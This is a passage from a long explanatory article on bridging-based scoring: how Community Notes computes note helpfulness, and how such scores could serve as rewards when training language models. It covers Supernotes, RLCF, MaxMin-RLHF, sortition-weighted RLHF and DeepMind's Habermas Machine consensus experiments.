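Several further checks can change or delay the result. Raters can tag a note "Incorrect", and if this tag is surprisingly common among raters the model predicts are unlikely to use it, the note needs a higher score to earn Helpful status, or the algorithm can deny it that status altogether (Community Notes, 2025). A rule from February 2025 gives Not Helpful status to notes that are rated poorly on both sides of the line. It applies when at least three raters on each side have rated the note, the average rating is at most 0.4 on each side, and the mean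 of the two averages is at most 0.3.

Community Notes also runs the same model on several subsets of the data and reconciles the results. The Core model covers notes whose ratings come mostly from countries where the programme is well established, such as the United States. A separate model covers expansion areas, where the programme started more recently. Topic models use only the notes on one subject, and they skip the rater filter because it would remove too many ratings from the smaller dataset.

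After a note qualifies as Helpful, X waits at least 30 minutes before displaying it to collect more ratings, and up to 180 minutes more if a second model predicts that the note will lose that status. The algorithm keeps re-evaluating notes as ratings arrive, so a note that X has already displayed can disappear again (Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs, 2026). The programme's developers Baxter, Coleman and colleagues, interviewed in *The Making of Community Notes*, said that scoring had run every three to five hours and would soon run within minutes.

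### Why notes with few ratings score lower

The penalties also lower the scores of good notes that few people have rated. If the note's factor and the raters' values are held fixed, Goyal and colleagues show that the intercept is

i(n) = Σ d / (N + λ)

where N is the number of ratings, λ is the penalty weight, and d is what remains of each rating after subtracting the global average, the rater's leniency and the viewpoint term. Without λ, this would be a plain average of the adjusted ratings. With it, the score starts near zero and approaches the average as ratings accumulate. Take λ = 2 as an illustration, and a note whose adjusted ratings average 0.5. It scores 0.36 with 5 ratings, 0.45 with 20 and 0.49 with 100, so it crosses the 0.40 threshold only because more people have seen it, although their opinion of it has not changed.

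The strength of the effect in practice depends on how the program weighs the penalties against the prediction errors. If the penalty applied only once per note, with its 2022 weight of 0.15, five ratings would already bring this note to 0.49. The formula in the 2022 paper is ambiguous about whether it applies only once.

The number of ratings a note receives seems to have a considerable effect on whether it reaches Helpful status. In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) studied notes by an AI writer and by people on the same posts. In the full data, 13% of the AI notes and 18% of the human notes reached Helpful status. When Li and Bakker recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post, which left about eight ratings per note, both shares fell to about 2%. They attribute the drop to the smaller number of ratings. Some of it could have other causes,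 since the two calculations did not cover exactly the same posts, but the remaining raters were about as lenient as the rest and had similar politics.

Notes that appear late, or on posts that few people see, collect fewer ratings and therefore receive lower intercepts. A reward model trained on published intercepts would learn this pattern. If such notes also tend to cover certain subjects, the model could learn to score answers on those subjects lower. A developer could leave out notes with few ratings, but would then know less about posts that attract little attention.

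The slowness comes partly from giving every rater the same weight after accounting for viewpoint. Goyal and colleagues added one number per rater, which measures how closely that person's ratings follow the notes' estimated quality. They tested this on 45 million ratings of 365,000 notes from the six months before the 2024 US election. On notes with many ratings, their version needed 26–40% fewer ratings to match the standard model's accuracy. However, their benchmark for accuracy came from the ratings themselves, because there is no agreed list of good notes.

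### What the rater factor measures

Community Notes uses contributors' ratings to find the single dimension that best explains why people rate the same notes differently. It does not ask contributors about their politics. Each rater and each note gets a position on that dimension, called a factor. The sign of a factor is arbitrary, because multiplying every factor by −1 leaves all the predicted ratings unchanged.

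In practice, the line usually matches the political left and right. Li and Bakker report that the factor aligns closely with political ideology, with negative values on the left and positive values on the right. *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025) compares 135 million ratings with separate estimates of political positions in 13 countries, and finds that the algorithm captures the main polarising dimension. This is good evidence that the score bridges political camps. It also fits how the model works, because the division that affects the most ratings reduces prediction errors the most.

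Placing raters on a single line can miss other disagreements, as can the single division that Polis and Remesh each use. In the pilot data, adding a second factor reduced the typical prediction error on unseen ratings only slightly, from 0.076 to 0.073, so Wojcik and colleagues kept one. But a second factor that matters little on average can still determine how people react to a particular subject. A one-factor model would treat the resulting objections as noise or as a sign that the note was generally less helpful. Separate topic models reduce this problem because each can fit its own line, but only for topics that Community Notes has defined and that have enough ratings.

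The factor can also shift when the incentives for raters change. In September 2022, the programme introduced Rating Impact, a score that rises when a contributor's ratings match a note's eventual status and falls when they don't. New contributors need a minimum score before they can write notes. Alimohammadi and colleagues compared the months before and after, and found that the share of raters on the minority side fell from 41.6% to 36.2%, and those who stayed there moved closer to the centre. Among 1,202 people active in both periods, the correlation between their ratings and the viewpoint term fell from 0.79 to 0.53.

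Alimohammadi and colleagues interpret this as strategic conformity, in which people in the minority began to rate as they expected the majority to. The timing fits, and long-standing users shifted more than newcomers. However, Twitter also opened notes to all US users and changed owners that October, so the new rule may not explain the whole change. If they are right, the algorithm has encouraged some of the agreement it finds. People who conform would look more moderate than they are, and their approval would count for more in the note intercept.

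### The 2022 evidence and what has changed since

Twitter tested the original matrix factorization method in survey experiments with users who were not Birdwatch contributors. Respondents saw potentially misleading tweets either alone or with a note underneath. A December 2021 survey of 7,387 people compared notes picked by different algorithms. People who saw notes picked by matrix factorization were 41% less likely to agree with the tweet's main claim than people who saw no note. Those who saw notes picked by Birdwatch's earlier rule, which required 84% of a note's ratings to be "helpful" regardless of who gave them, were 22% less likely to agree than people who saw no note. Respondents also found the matrix factorization notes more helpful than those from the baselines, by about 3 percentage points among Democrats and 10 among Republicans.

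The researchers used this survey to choose the algorithm, so the winner's results may be partly luck. A second survey, in April 2022, tested the chosen algorithm on 46 notes with 15,935 people and found that the notes reduced agreement by about 26%. The effect did not differ significantly between Democrats and Republicans, which is the best evidence that the method informed readers across party lines. However, nearly 80% of Democrats found the notes helpful, compared with only about half of Republicans. The second survey did not include notes picked by the earlier rule, so only the first survey supports the claim that bridging beats a supermajority.

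In a separate experiment on Twitter, people who saw notes were 25–34% less likely to like or retweet the posts. None of these measures shows that the notes were true. Wojcik and colleagues counted a note as informative if it made readers less likely to agree with a misleading tweet, which a persuasive note containing a mistake could also do. When they asked respondents to judge the tweet's accuracy instead, the notes had no significant effect.

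The surveys also tested a much smaller system than today's. After filtering out notes and raters with little data, the pilot had about 124,000 ratings from 3,261 people. The model recorded each rating as helpful or unhelpful, without the middle value it now uses. By March 2025, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti counted 135 million ratings. The basic equation is still in use, but the topic models, delays and extra rules came later, so the 2022 results don't measure their effect.

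The scoring is still changing. According to a public comment to the Oversight Board (2025), which reviews Meta's content decisions, X announced a pilot of a new scoring method in November 2025 after criticism that notes appeared too slowly. This is probably the experimental "Gaussian Model" that Community Notes announced and first showed results from to a random test group. The programme has also begun to preview some notes that get strongly positive early ratings from raters with different perspectives, and to check the scores of would-be Helpful notes against ratings from randomly sampled contributors. A developer who trained a model on the whole archive of note statuses would therefore mix outcomes from several scoring systems. To get a consistent reward, the developer would have to rerun one version of the algorithm on all the ratings.

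## How a bridging score becomes a reward for a language model

Polis, Remesh and Community Notes score text after people have voted on it. During fine-tuning, a language model writes a very large number of new answers, and the training algorithm needs a score for each one before it can continue. Collecting human ratings for these answers would take far too long. On X, a note effectively needs at least 10 ratings to reach Helpful status. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026) report in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* that 54% of the notes still awaiting a verdict have fewer. A bridging reward therefore has to be based on predictions of how people would rate an answer.

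### Reinforcement learning from community feedback

In June 2025, Li and colleagues proposed a way to do this for Community Notes, which they call reinforcement learning from community feedback (RLCF). It works like RLHF but calculates the reward differently:

1. A model trained on past ratings predicts how various types of users would rate a draft note.
2. The Community Notes formula turns these predicted ratings into a note intercept.
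3. The training algorithm uses that intercept as the reward, so drafts with a high predicted intercept become more probable.

Li and colleagues present this as a direction for research, without an experiment, and leave most of the details open.

The second step is easier than fitting the full Community Notes model, because past ratings have already fixed the global average μ and each rater's leniency h(u) and factor f(u). Only the draft's own intercept i and factor g are unknown. If e(u) is a predicted rating minus μ and h(u), the algorithm can choose i and g to minimise

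Σ (e(u) − i − f(u) · g)²

This amounts to plotting each adjusted rating against the rater's factor and fitting a straight line. The intercept is the line's height at a factor of zero, midway between the two sides. Suppose three raters have a factor of 1 and a predicted rating of 0.9, a fourth has a factor of −1 and a predicted rating of 0.3, and all four are equally lenient. The plain average is 0.75. The line runs from 0.3 on one side to 0.9 on the other, so its height in the middle is 0.6 before subtracting μ, regardless of the extra raters on one side.

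*AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (Tong, Li et al., 2026) also uses the name RLCF, but for an unrelated method that trains on citation counts. A judge model learned from 720,341 pairs of papers, matched by field and date, to predict which paper in each pair had more citations. Its judgments then served as the reward for a second model that proposes research ideas. This is not bridging, because a paper can get many citations from one school of thought even if every other school rejects it.

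### Why predict ratings before the score

A simpler design would train the reward model on each note's final score or status. The dataset *COMMUNITYNOTES* (2025) labels notes this way, and a component of the main AI note writer on X predicts directly whether a note will reach Helpful status. Li and colleagues recommend predicting individual ratings instead, mainly to use the whole community's varied judgements.

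Notes with few ratings get lower scores, and a model trained on final scores would learn to reproduce this pattern. Rating counts can differ widely. In the field study by Li and Bakker, human notes had a median of 51 ratings and AI notes had 22. A developer who uses predicted ratings can avoid this problem by giving every draft the same number of simulated raters.

Individual ratings also contain more information than a final score. By October 2024, Community Notes had 78.8 million ratings of 1.28 million notes, or about 60 per note. A final score reduces those 60 ratings to one number and doesn't show who objected. A developer who predicts individual ratings can also change the scoring formula later, for example from the note intercept to the product that Polis uses, without training a new predictor.

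This design also has weaknesses. Contributors choose which notes to rate, so the model learns the opinions of people who wanted to rate that kind of note and must extrapolate to everyone else. Adding more simulated raters also doesn't correct errors they all share, such as overestimating how much people on both sides like a confident tone.

### Supernotes: a simulated jury without retraining

De, Baxter and colleagues (2024), in *Supernotes*, had already built and tested most of this process, but not the fine-tuning. They found that X never displays a note on 91% of the posts for which one is proposed. Proposed notes are often one-sided or contain only part of the relevant context. They therefore used a language model to merge the existing notes on a post into a new one, called a Supernote.

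GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, wrote 100 drafts for each post. The prompts used different selections and orderings of the existing notes, along with contributors' ratings and tags for those notes. A second model, the personalised helpfulness model, then predicted how individual raters would rate each draft. It takes 512 numbers representing the post, 512 representing the note, and two describing the rater (the rater factor and leniency), and outputs a probability for each of the three possible ratings.

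De and colleagues used 2.1 million ratings of English-language notes for this second model, training it on the oldest 80% and testing it on the newest 10%. The best version was a ten-layer neural network with an AUC of 0.85, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. The model describes each rater with only two numbers, viewpoint and leniency, so its simulated raters can't differ in other ways, such as being a doctor or living in the town that a post is about.

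To score a draft, the researchers sampled raters at random from the Community Notes data, predicted a rating from each and solved for the note intercept with the straight-line method. They call this set of predicted ratings a simulated jury. They drew each juror's rating at random according to the predicted probabilities, instead of taking the most likely rating. Suppose every juror has a 60% chance of answering "helpful" and a 20% chance of giving each of the other two answers. Taking the most likely rating would make every juror answer "helpful", with an average of 1, although the expected rating is 0.7.

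On real notes, predicted intercepts were off by 0.16 on average with the most likely rating and by 0.09 with random draws. For training, a developer could use each juror's expected rating, which would give the same intercept on average as random draws, without the noise.

An error of 0.09 is still large compared with the differences between notes. When De and colleagues used the jury to pick the highest-scoring note on a post, it was right 70% of the time, about twice as often as guessing would be. Its accuracy was 76% with two notes to choose from, but 49% with more than three. Choosing among 100 similar drafts is probably harder, and these tests used notes written by people, not by a language model.

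The system also discarded drafts that were opinionated, were too long or contained links absent from the existing notes. It then chose the remaining draft with the highest predicted intercept as the Supernote. The system did not use the scores to train GPT-4o-mini.

The main test used 100 posts and 42 US adults, half of them left-leaning and half right-leaning. Each person compared the Supernote with the best existing note on 12 posts, without knowing which was which, and participants chose the Supernote 75.2% of the time. They also rated ten notes that had divided real contributors. The researchers used those ratings to estimate each participant's rater factor, then scored the Supernotes and the existing notes with the Community Notes algorithm. The average intercept was 0.32 for Supernotes and 0.24 for the best existing notes, which suggests that participants on both the left and the right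 preferred Supernotes.

But the 100 posts were not typical, because De and colleagues included only posts for which the simulated jury gave the Supernote an intercept above 0.40 and above that of the best existing note. With real ratings, the Supernotes' average intercept was 0.32, below the threshold they had all passed in simulation. Some of this shortfall may come from having only about five ratings per Supernote, since few ratings mean a lower score. A shortfall is also expected when a system picks the draft with the highest of 100 imperfect predictions, because the model has often overrated that draft. Training on these predictions would select for such errors more strongly.

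The 75.2% figure combines the benefit of merging several notes with the benefit of choosing a good draft. In a follow-up with 20 people and 40 posts, De and colleagues compared each Supernote with a random draft from the same language model. Participants preferred the Supernote 61.5% of the time, and 59.1% of the time when both drafts used the same existing notes (95% confidence interval 50% to 68%). The scoring step therefore seems to help, though less than one would infer from the 75.2% figure. Neither experiment compared the note intercept with a plain average of the same predicted ratings, so the results do not show that bridging itself improved the choice.

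### When the formula makes a difference

In this example, two equally large groups rate three answers to the same question. The partisan answer has 90% approval in the first group and 30% in the second. The even answer has 60% in both, and the tilted answer has 70% and 50%. The last column assumes that the groups have rater factors of 1 and −1 and are equally lenient.

| Answer | Approval rates | Average | Product (Polis) | Minimum (Remesh) | Note intercept before subtracting μ |
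|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partisan | 0.9 and 0.3 | 0.60 | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Even | 0.6 and 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Tilted | 0.7 and 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.60 |

A reward based on the average would not train the model to favor any of the three answers. The product and the minimum both rank the even answer first and the partisan answer last. The tilted answer scores almost as high as the even one by the product, but clearly lower by the minimum.

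The note intercept also fails to separate the answers, because here it equals the average of the two groups' approval rates, minus μ. This is a problem for RLCF as proposed, which has no counterpart to the 0.40 threshold in Community Notes. A developer could reward only drafts that pass 0.40, but if few drafts passed at first, the model would have little to learn from. It may be simpler to keep the predicted ratings and take their product or minimum.

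Ordinary RLHF learns from comparisons between answers instead of averaging approval rates, but in this example it can produce the same outcome. Suppose raters always choose an answer they approve of over one they don't, and otherwise choose at random. Each pair of answers then splits the raters evenly, so the reward model gives all three answers the same score.

The comparisons can also mislead when some people care more than others. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) describes the RLHF reward model as representing a "mythical user" whose preferences best fit everybody's choices. The paper measures the loss by a ratio called distortion, which is the highest average benefit any model could give users divided by the average benefit the trained model gives them. A distortion of 1 means nothing is lost.

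Let κ measure how reliably people choose the answer that benefits them more. Gölz and colleagues proved that when κ is large and each person makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below about κ/2. RLHF has a worst-case distortion of at least about κ, and this can grow exponentially with κ when training must also keep the model close to its starting point. Nash learning from human feedback achieves the κ/2 limit. It optimizes for a mix of answers that no other mix beats in head-to-head comparisons.

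These worst cases don't measure how much a typical chatbot loses, but they show that pairwise comparisons omit useful information about how strongly people feel. Ratings of individual answers preserve some of it, since a person can call one answer "somewhat helpful" and another "not helpful". RLCF therefore differs from RLHF both in the feedback it uses and in how it combines that feedback. A fair test of bridging would need to compare different formulas on the same ratings.

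### Selecting drafts, building pairs and reinforcement learning

The mildest way to use a bridging score is to generate several drafts and keep the best one, as in Supernotes. This requires no training, but each answer takes the compute needed to generate all the drafts. Picking the best of 100 drafts can also make any particular answer only up to 100 times more probable, so text that the original model would almost never write remains unlikely.

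A developer can also use the scores to build preference pairs. The language model writes several answers to a prompt, and in each pair the answer with the higher bridging score becomes the preferred one. An algorithm called direct preference optimisation then trains the language model on the pairs without a separate reward model. For a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻, it minimises

−log σ( β · [ log( π(y⁺ | x) / π₀(y⁺ | x) ) − log( π(y⁻ | x) / π₀(y⁻ | x) ) ] )

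where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), and π and π₀ are the model in training and the starting model, as before. This value falls as the preferred answer becomes more probable relative to the rejected one.

A pair records which answer scored higher but not by how much. With the product as the score, "even beats tilted" counts as much as "even beats partisan", although the first gap is 0.01 and the second is 0.09. Since the Supernotes predictions were off by 0.09 on average, many close pairs would be in the wrong order. Requiring a minimum gap would remove the least reliable pairs but leave less training data.

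Reinforcement learning uses the size of the gaps and scores new answers throughout training. In the version that Tong and colleagues use, the model writes a group of answers to the same prompt, and the algorithm converts each reward r into

(r − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Training makes answers with positive values more probable and answers with negative values less probable. For the partisan, even and tilted answers, the product gives −1.41, 0.83 and 0.58, while the minimum gives −1.34, 1.07 and 0.27. Training on the product would encourage the tilted answer about twice as strongly as training on the minimum. With the average as the reward, all three answers have the same score, so the model learns nothing from the group.

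Because of this rescaling, it doesn't matter that products tend to be smaller than averages. But rescaling magnifies noise. If three answers are equally good and their predicted scores differ by a hundredth, dividing by the standard deviation turns those errors into training signals as strong as the signals from real differences. Compared with selection among drafts, reinforcement learning has the further problem that it can keep moving the model toward text unlike anything in the predictor's training data, where the predictor's errors are hardest to detect.

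### Training for the group with the lowest reward

The use of a minimum as a training objective has precedents outside bridging research. The best known is the method in Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, which learns a separate reward model for each group of raters. If the groups are unknown, the method assigns each person to the reward model that best explains their choices, refits the reward models and repeats until the assignments settle. At each training step, it finds the group whose average reward is lowest and updates the language model to raise that group's reward. The objective is to maximise

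min over groups u of E[ r_u(x, y) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where E averages over prompts and answers, r_u is the reward model for group u, and KL(π ‖ π₀) is the average drift from the starting model.

The first experiment used GPT-2, an older OpenAI model, to write film reviews. In the preference data, 80% of the simulated users wanted positive reviews and 20% wanted short ones. Training on a single reward produced positive reviews that were too long for the minority, while MaxMin-RLHF produced reviews that were positive and short. The test was favourable to MaxMin-RLHF because a short, positive review completely satisfies both groups.

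A second experiment used a larger model, Tulu2-7B, with GPT-4 simulating the users. When the two groups were equal in size, a single reward model predicted the second group's choices correctly 70% of the time. When the first group was ten times larger, accuracy fell to 42%, worse than guessing. The language model trained on that reward beat the original Tulu2-7B 55% of the time by the majority's standards, but only 45% by the minority's. The model trained with MaxMin-RLHF beat it 57.5% of the time by the majority's standards and 60% by the minority's. GPT-4 also judged these comparisons, on only 50 prompts, so the results are weak evidence of how real groups of people would respond.

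With only the question in the earlier example, MaxMin-RLHF would favor the even answer, as Remesh's score does. Across many prompts, however, it differs from bridging, because it averages each group's approval over all the prompts before taking the minimum, while a bridging reward takes the minimum for each answer. Suppose a model gives an answer on gun control with approval rates of 0.9 in one group and 0.3 in the other, and an answer on immigration with 0.3 and 0.9. Each group's average is 0.6, so MaxMin-RLHF would rate this model the same as one whose answers to both questions get 0.6 from each group. A bridging reward would give the first model 0.3 for each answer and the second 0.6.

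Later work has mostly tried to make better use of data from all the groups. Mukherjee and colleagues found that a minority needed to make up roughly 20% of the data before MaxMin-RLHF served it about as well as the majority. Their alternative learns what the groups have in common. *APPA* (2026) objects that MaxMin-RLHF ignores all but the worst-off group at each step, and instead gives every group a weight that changes during training.

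The setup in *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) is closer to what bridging would need. A separate predictor for each group scores every new answer, and a central server combines the scores into one reward. A developer could combine them by taking their product or minimum, so bridging would need reliable predictions for each group but no new training method.

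Chakraborty and colleagues also object that consensus-based methods may underrepresent marginalised groups. As with the low-income students in the college example, a bridging reward protects a minority only if the division into groups takes that minority into account.

### Changing who rates

Another response to one-sided training data is to change the raters and keep the formula. If 80% of the raters belonged to the first group in the example, the average would be 0.78 for the partisan answer, 0.66 for the tilted answer and 0.60 for the even answer, so averaging would favour the partisan answer. A panel with equal numbers from both groups would only restore the three-way tie. The product and the minimum of the groups' approval rates don't depend on the number of raters in each group, provided each group has enough raters to estimate its rate.

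Sana, Wu and Wells (2026), in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, tested the effect of changing the raters. Sortition means choosing people by lottery, as many citizens' assemblies do. The researchers used PRISM, a public dataset in which people scored chatbot answers and gave details such as their age and religion. The Hard Panel method drew 145 of the 1,394 raters by lottery to match US adults on seven characteristics, and trained only on their preferences. The Soft Panel method kept all the raters but weighted each one by their probability of being selected in the lottery.

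Sana and colleagues trained three sizes of Llama, Meta's open model. They used GPT-5.2 to judge the answers against 75 principles that about 1,000 US adults had helped write. For the largest model, which has 8 billion parameters, the Hard Panel version beat a version trained on all the raters 61.8% of the time, while the Soft Panel version beat it only 52% of the time.

This difference is surprising because the researchers also proved that the Soft Panel's training objective equals the Hard Panel's objective averaged over all possible panels. If representativeness alone explained the results, the two methods should have performed similarly. The one panel the lottery produced may have been unusually good, or repeated training on a smaller dataset may have helped. Sana and colleagues found that the ranking held when they shortened the Hard Panel's training, but they did not try other panels.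 Only 56 of the 145 panel members came from PRISM's US sample, so matching on demographics did not make this a panel of Americans.

*Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) separates the choice of whose feedback to collect from the choice of a training objective that protects the worst-off group. A bridging reward involves both choices. De and colleagues sampled their jurors from people who rate notes on X, so their score estimates agreement within that population. A more representative jury would change the reward even with the same formula.

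### From notes to general chat

Community Notes can infer rater factors because many people rate the same notes. Chatbot users mostly rate answers in their own conversations, which nobody else has seen. If one user likes an answer about taxes and another dislikes an answer about diets, we learn nothing about whether the two usually disagree. Even in PRISM, where people scored several answers to the same message, Sana and colleagues compared scores only within one turn of one person's conversation, because one person's 70 may mean the same as another's 90.

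A developer could group users by party or age, as Remesh does, but would have to know those details and decide in advance which divisions matter. Alternatively, all raters could judge the same small set of divisive items, as De and colleagues had them do with ten notes. Those ten were enough to place people on a line that millions of earlier ratings had established. For subjects outside Community Notes, someone would first have to collect ratings to establish such a line.

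A third option is to predict ratings from what people have written about their views. *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) gives a language model a person's written opinion, measures the probability the model then assigns to a proposed statement, and checks this measure against the person's own ratings. This method needs no shared rating history, but the data cover only 42 people and one topic, abortion, on which written opinions are likely to be unusually informative.

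Many requests to a chatbot also have no opposing sides. If someone asks for help with a spreadsheet, people on the left and right will probably like the same answers. When both groups approve at the same rate, the product of their approval rates is the square of that rate, so bridging ranks answers in the same order as ordinary approval. Taking the minimum of two noisy predictions instead can make the reward less reliable. Any disagreements may be between beginners and experts, which a political rater factor would not capture. A developer would therefore have to decide which prompts should use a bridging reward and how to combine it with the rewards for everything else.

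A user may also want something that others would dislike. If a student asks for the opening speech on one side of a debate, a good answer should be one-sided, and a jury drawn from both sides could mark it down for that. The jurors would have to judge how well the answer fulfils the request, not whether they agree with it. A model can learn little about that distinction from Community Notes data, because every note has the same purpose.

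Finally, a chatbot, unlike a note, can give different people different answers. In the earlier example, giving the partisan answer to the first group and the even answer to the second would produce approval rates of 0.9 and 0.6. Their average, 0.75, is higher than for any shared answer. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) presents a method that adapts answers to the groups a user belongs to, which may overlap. In a test with people's ratings of four coffees, the average distortion for the worst-served group was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning from human feedback.

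Personalizing political information may do harm that personalizing coffee does not. Li and colleagues argue that as personal AI agents increasingly tailor what people read, a system that shows everyone the same widely accepted context could help preserve a common basis for discussion. This is a stronger reason to apply bridging to text that many people will see, such as a note or a public summary, than to train a chatbot's private answers with it, because even a well-balanced private answer does not give people on opposing sides anything in common to discuss.

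## Experiments in training models to write consensus statements

Before De and colleagues published Supernotes, researchers at Google DeepMind used predicted approval from people who disagree to guide a language model's writing. In two studies, published in 2022 and 2024, small groups wrote their opinions on a political question and a fine-tuned model wrote a statement for the whole group. Participants preferred these statements to several alternatives, including statements by human mediators. However, the fine-tuning only taught the models to imitate statements that earlier participants had rated highly. The researchers used predicted approval to choose among finished drafts, so neither study shows what happens when reinforcement learning trains a model to maximize it.

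### Predicting each person's agreement

Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, collected written opinions on thousands of moral and political questions, such as whether to raise taxes on the rich. Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model with 70 billion parameters, used the opinions of a small group to write candidate consensus statements. The group's members rated each candidate's quality and how much they agreed with it. The researchers then fine-tuned Chinchilla on the highly rated candidates.

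They also used the ratings to train a reward model. Besides the question and the statement, it takes a third input, the opinion that a particular person wrote:

u(i) = r(question, opinion of person i, statement)

The same statement can therefore get a high score for one member of the group and a low score for another. A written opinion contains far more information about the question than the two numbers per rater in Supernotes, but someone has to collect new opinions for every question.

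To score a statement for the whole group, Bakker and colleagues combined the individual predictions with a social welfare function, a formula that turns the benefits to several people into one number. They used a family with an adjustable parameter α:

W(u) = ( (1/n) · Σ u(i)^(1−α) )^(1/(1−α))

This is the p-mean from the work on Polis, with p = 1 − α, applied to people instead of groups. As α increases, it moves from the plain average at α = 0, through the geometric mean (the n-th root of the product) as α approaches 1, toward the lowest individual score. For example, one statement might have predicted scores of 0.9 for four members and 0.2 for the fifth, while another has 0.7 for all five. The first has the higher average (0.76 against 0.70), but the second has the higher geometric mean (0.70 against 0.67) and the higher minimum.

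For each new group, the fine-tuned model wrote 16 candidates and the system returned the one with the highest welfare score. The choice of α made no clear difference to how people rated the results. This may be because candidates written by one model from the same opinions tend to be similar, so the one with the best average is often also the one with the best minimum. The formula might still matter in reinforcement learning, which could move a model much further toward whatever the formula rewards.

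More than 70% of the time, participants preferred the best model's statements to those of models that had only been prompted. The best model also did significantly better than the same fine-tuned model without the ranking step. This is the most useful comparison for a bridging reward because it shows that using predicted approval to rank statements improved on imitating good examples alone.

The statements also beat the best opinion written by a member of the group more than 65% of the time. This was a fairly easy test because the members had written to express their own views, not to win over the others.

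In another experiment, the researchers secretly left some members' opinions out of the model's input. The excluded members were more likely to disagree with the resulting statement, which suggests that the model was using the opinions it received rather than writing pleasant text that anyone would accept.

### How the Habermas Machine works

The second system takes its name from the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that agreement would emerge if rational people deliberated under ideal conditions. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested it in experiments with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. Participants usually worked in groups of five and discussed three questions in about an hour, without speaking to each other:

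1. Each person spends five minutes writing a private opinion, on average 65 words long.
2. The Habermas Machine writes several group statements, and the participants rate and rank them.
3. Each person writes a private critique of the winning statement.
4. The machine writes revised statements from the opinions, the first winner and the critiques, and the participants rank these too.
5. Each person chooses between the first winner and the revised winner.

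The generator is again a 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla. Tessler and colleagues fine-tuned it on highly rated statements from 578 earlier groups, with 2,473 participants and 1,630 questions. The personalised reward model is a 1.4-billion-parameter Chinchilla. They trained it on pairs of statements that a participant had ranked, using the same formula as the InstructGPT reward model, but its input also included that participant's opinion and any critique they had written.

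Each statement that participants see is the winner of a simulated election. The generator writes 16 candidates, the reward model predicts how every member would rank them, and a voting rule called the Schulze method picks the winner. This method compares the candidates two at a time, and a candidate that beats every other by a majority wins. Sometimes the majorities go in a circle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. The method then compares chains of victories that link one candidate to another, treating each chain as only as strong as its narrowest victory. It picks the candidate whose strongest chain to each rival is at least as strong as the rival's strongest chain back.

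Training on pairs of statements shows how much more a person would like one than the other, but it gives no natural scale for comparing two people's satisfaction. A welfare function that takes an average or a minimum needs such a scale. Replacing it with an election removes that need, because an election uses only each person's ranking of the statements, though it therefore ignores how strongly people feel. Tessler and colleagues chose the Schulze method for a different reason: it prevents near-identical candidates from splitting the vote.

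### Comparison with human mediators

Tessler and colleagues recruited 75 groups of six and randomly chose one person in each group as the mediator. The mediators received training, plus a bonus for each statement that the group preferred to the machine's. Participants preferred the machine's statements to the mediators' 56% of the time, endorsed them more strongly, and rated their quality higher.

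The machine's statements were longer, averaging 126 words compared with 105, and people tended to rate longer statements higher. But the difference in endorsement remained after the researchers controlled for length. A separate panel of 155 raters found the machine's statements clearer, more informative and better at capturing the majority's view. The panel's ratings did not differ significantly on whether the statements summarised the opinions fairly or included the minority's view.

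The mediators were members of the public, so the result does not show that the machine is better than a professional. The comparison also left out the critique round on both sides, although critiques seem to help the machine considerably. In three further sets of groups, with 1,692 participants, people preferred the revised statement to the first winning statement 64% to 68% of the time. People might favour a revision simply because they have worked on it, so Tessler and colleagues had another 50 groups write critiques and then rank statements, only some of which took the critiques into account. The groups ranked those statements higher.

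A human mediator does more for a group than write a statement. Communications of the ACM's *Computation and Deliberation* accepts the statistics but argues that AI should support the human and relational parts of deliberation. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure lacks nonverbal cues and gives people no chance to build relationships. This objection is weaker when the same method is used to train a model that writes notes or summaries than when the machine replaces a meeting, because nobody was going to meet over the notes or summaries anyway.

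### Whether groups became less divided

Participants rated their position on each issue before and after the discussion. Tessler and colleagues measured group agreement as the difference between the share of members on one side and the share on the other. In a group of five, a three-to-two split scores 20 percentage points, a four-to-one split scores 60, and unanimity scores 100.

Group agreement rose by about 8 points on average. One person switching from the minority to the majority raises the score by 40 points, so the average rise equals one such switch in every five groups. In one set of groups, the share that was unanimous rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. Participants reported that their view had moved closer to the group's in 30% of rounds and had not changed in 60%.

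To test whether reading other people's views was enough to cause this convergence, the researchers had 372 people rate one another's opinions without seeing a group statement. Their agreement did not change, but they could not discuss anything, so the comparison is weak evidence about ordinary conversation. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026) compared groups that deliberated after an AI helped each member reflect with groups that deliberated without this step. The distance between the most extreme opinions in a group shrank by 0.56 points with AI-guided reflection, but it also shrank by 0.37 points in the control groups. Human mediators also seem to help. In an exploratory analysis, Tessler and colleagues found similar convergence in rounds where the human's statement had beaten the machine's.

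The measure also rises when a minority gives in. The larger side grew in 29% to 32% of rounds and the smaller side in 20% to 26%, so people moved toward the majority more often than away from it. Tessler and colleagues found no link between this movement and how many of the statements leaned toward the majority, and concluded that the content of the statements had changed people's minds. Their data cannot show whether people moved because they had heard a better argument or because they disliked being outnumbered.

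The researchers repeated the procedure with 200 people chosen to represent the UK population, in an online citizens' assembly that met for three weekly sessions in 2023. Endorsement was similarly high, and group agreement rose again. All the groups discussed the same nine questions, and on five of them there was some evidence that the groups' opinions moved in the same direction. Agreement that the country should try to reduce its prison population rose from 60% to 75%, and support for making asylum easier rose from 39% to 51%. Views on Brexit did not move. A political slant in the model could cause a common shift, so the researchers tested whether groups moved toward the side their statements favoured. They found no significant relationship.

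### Whether minority views survived

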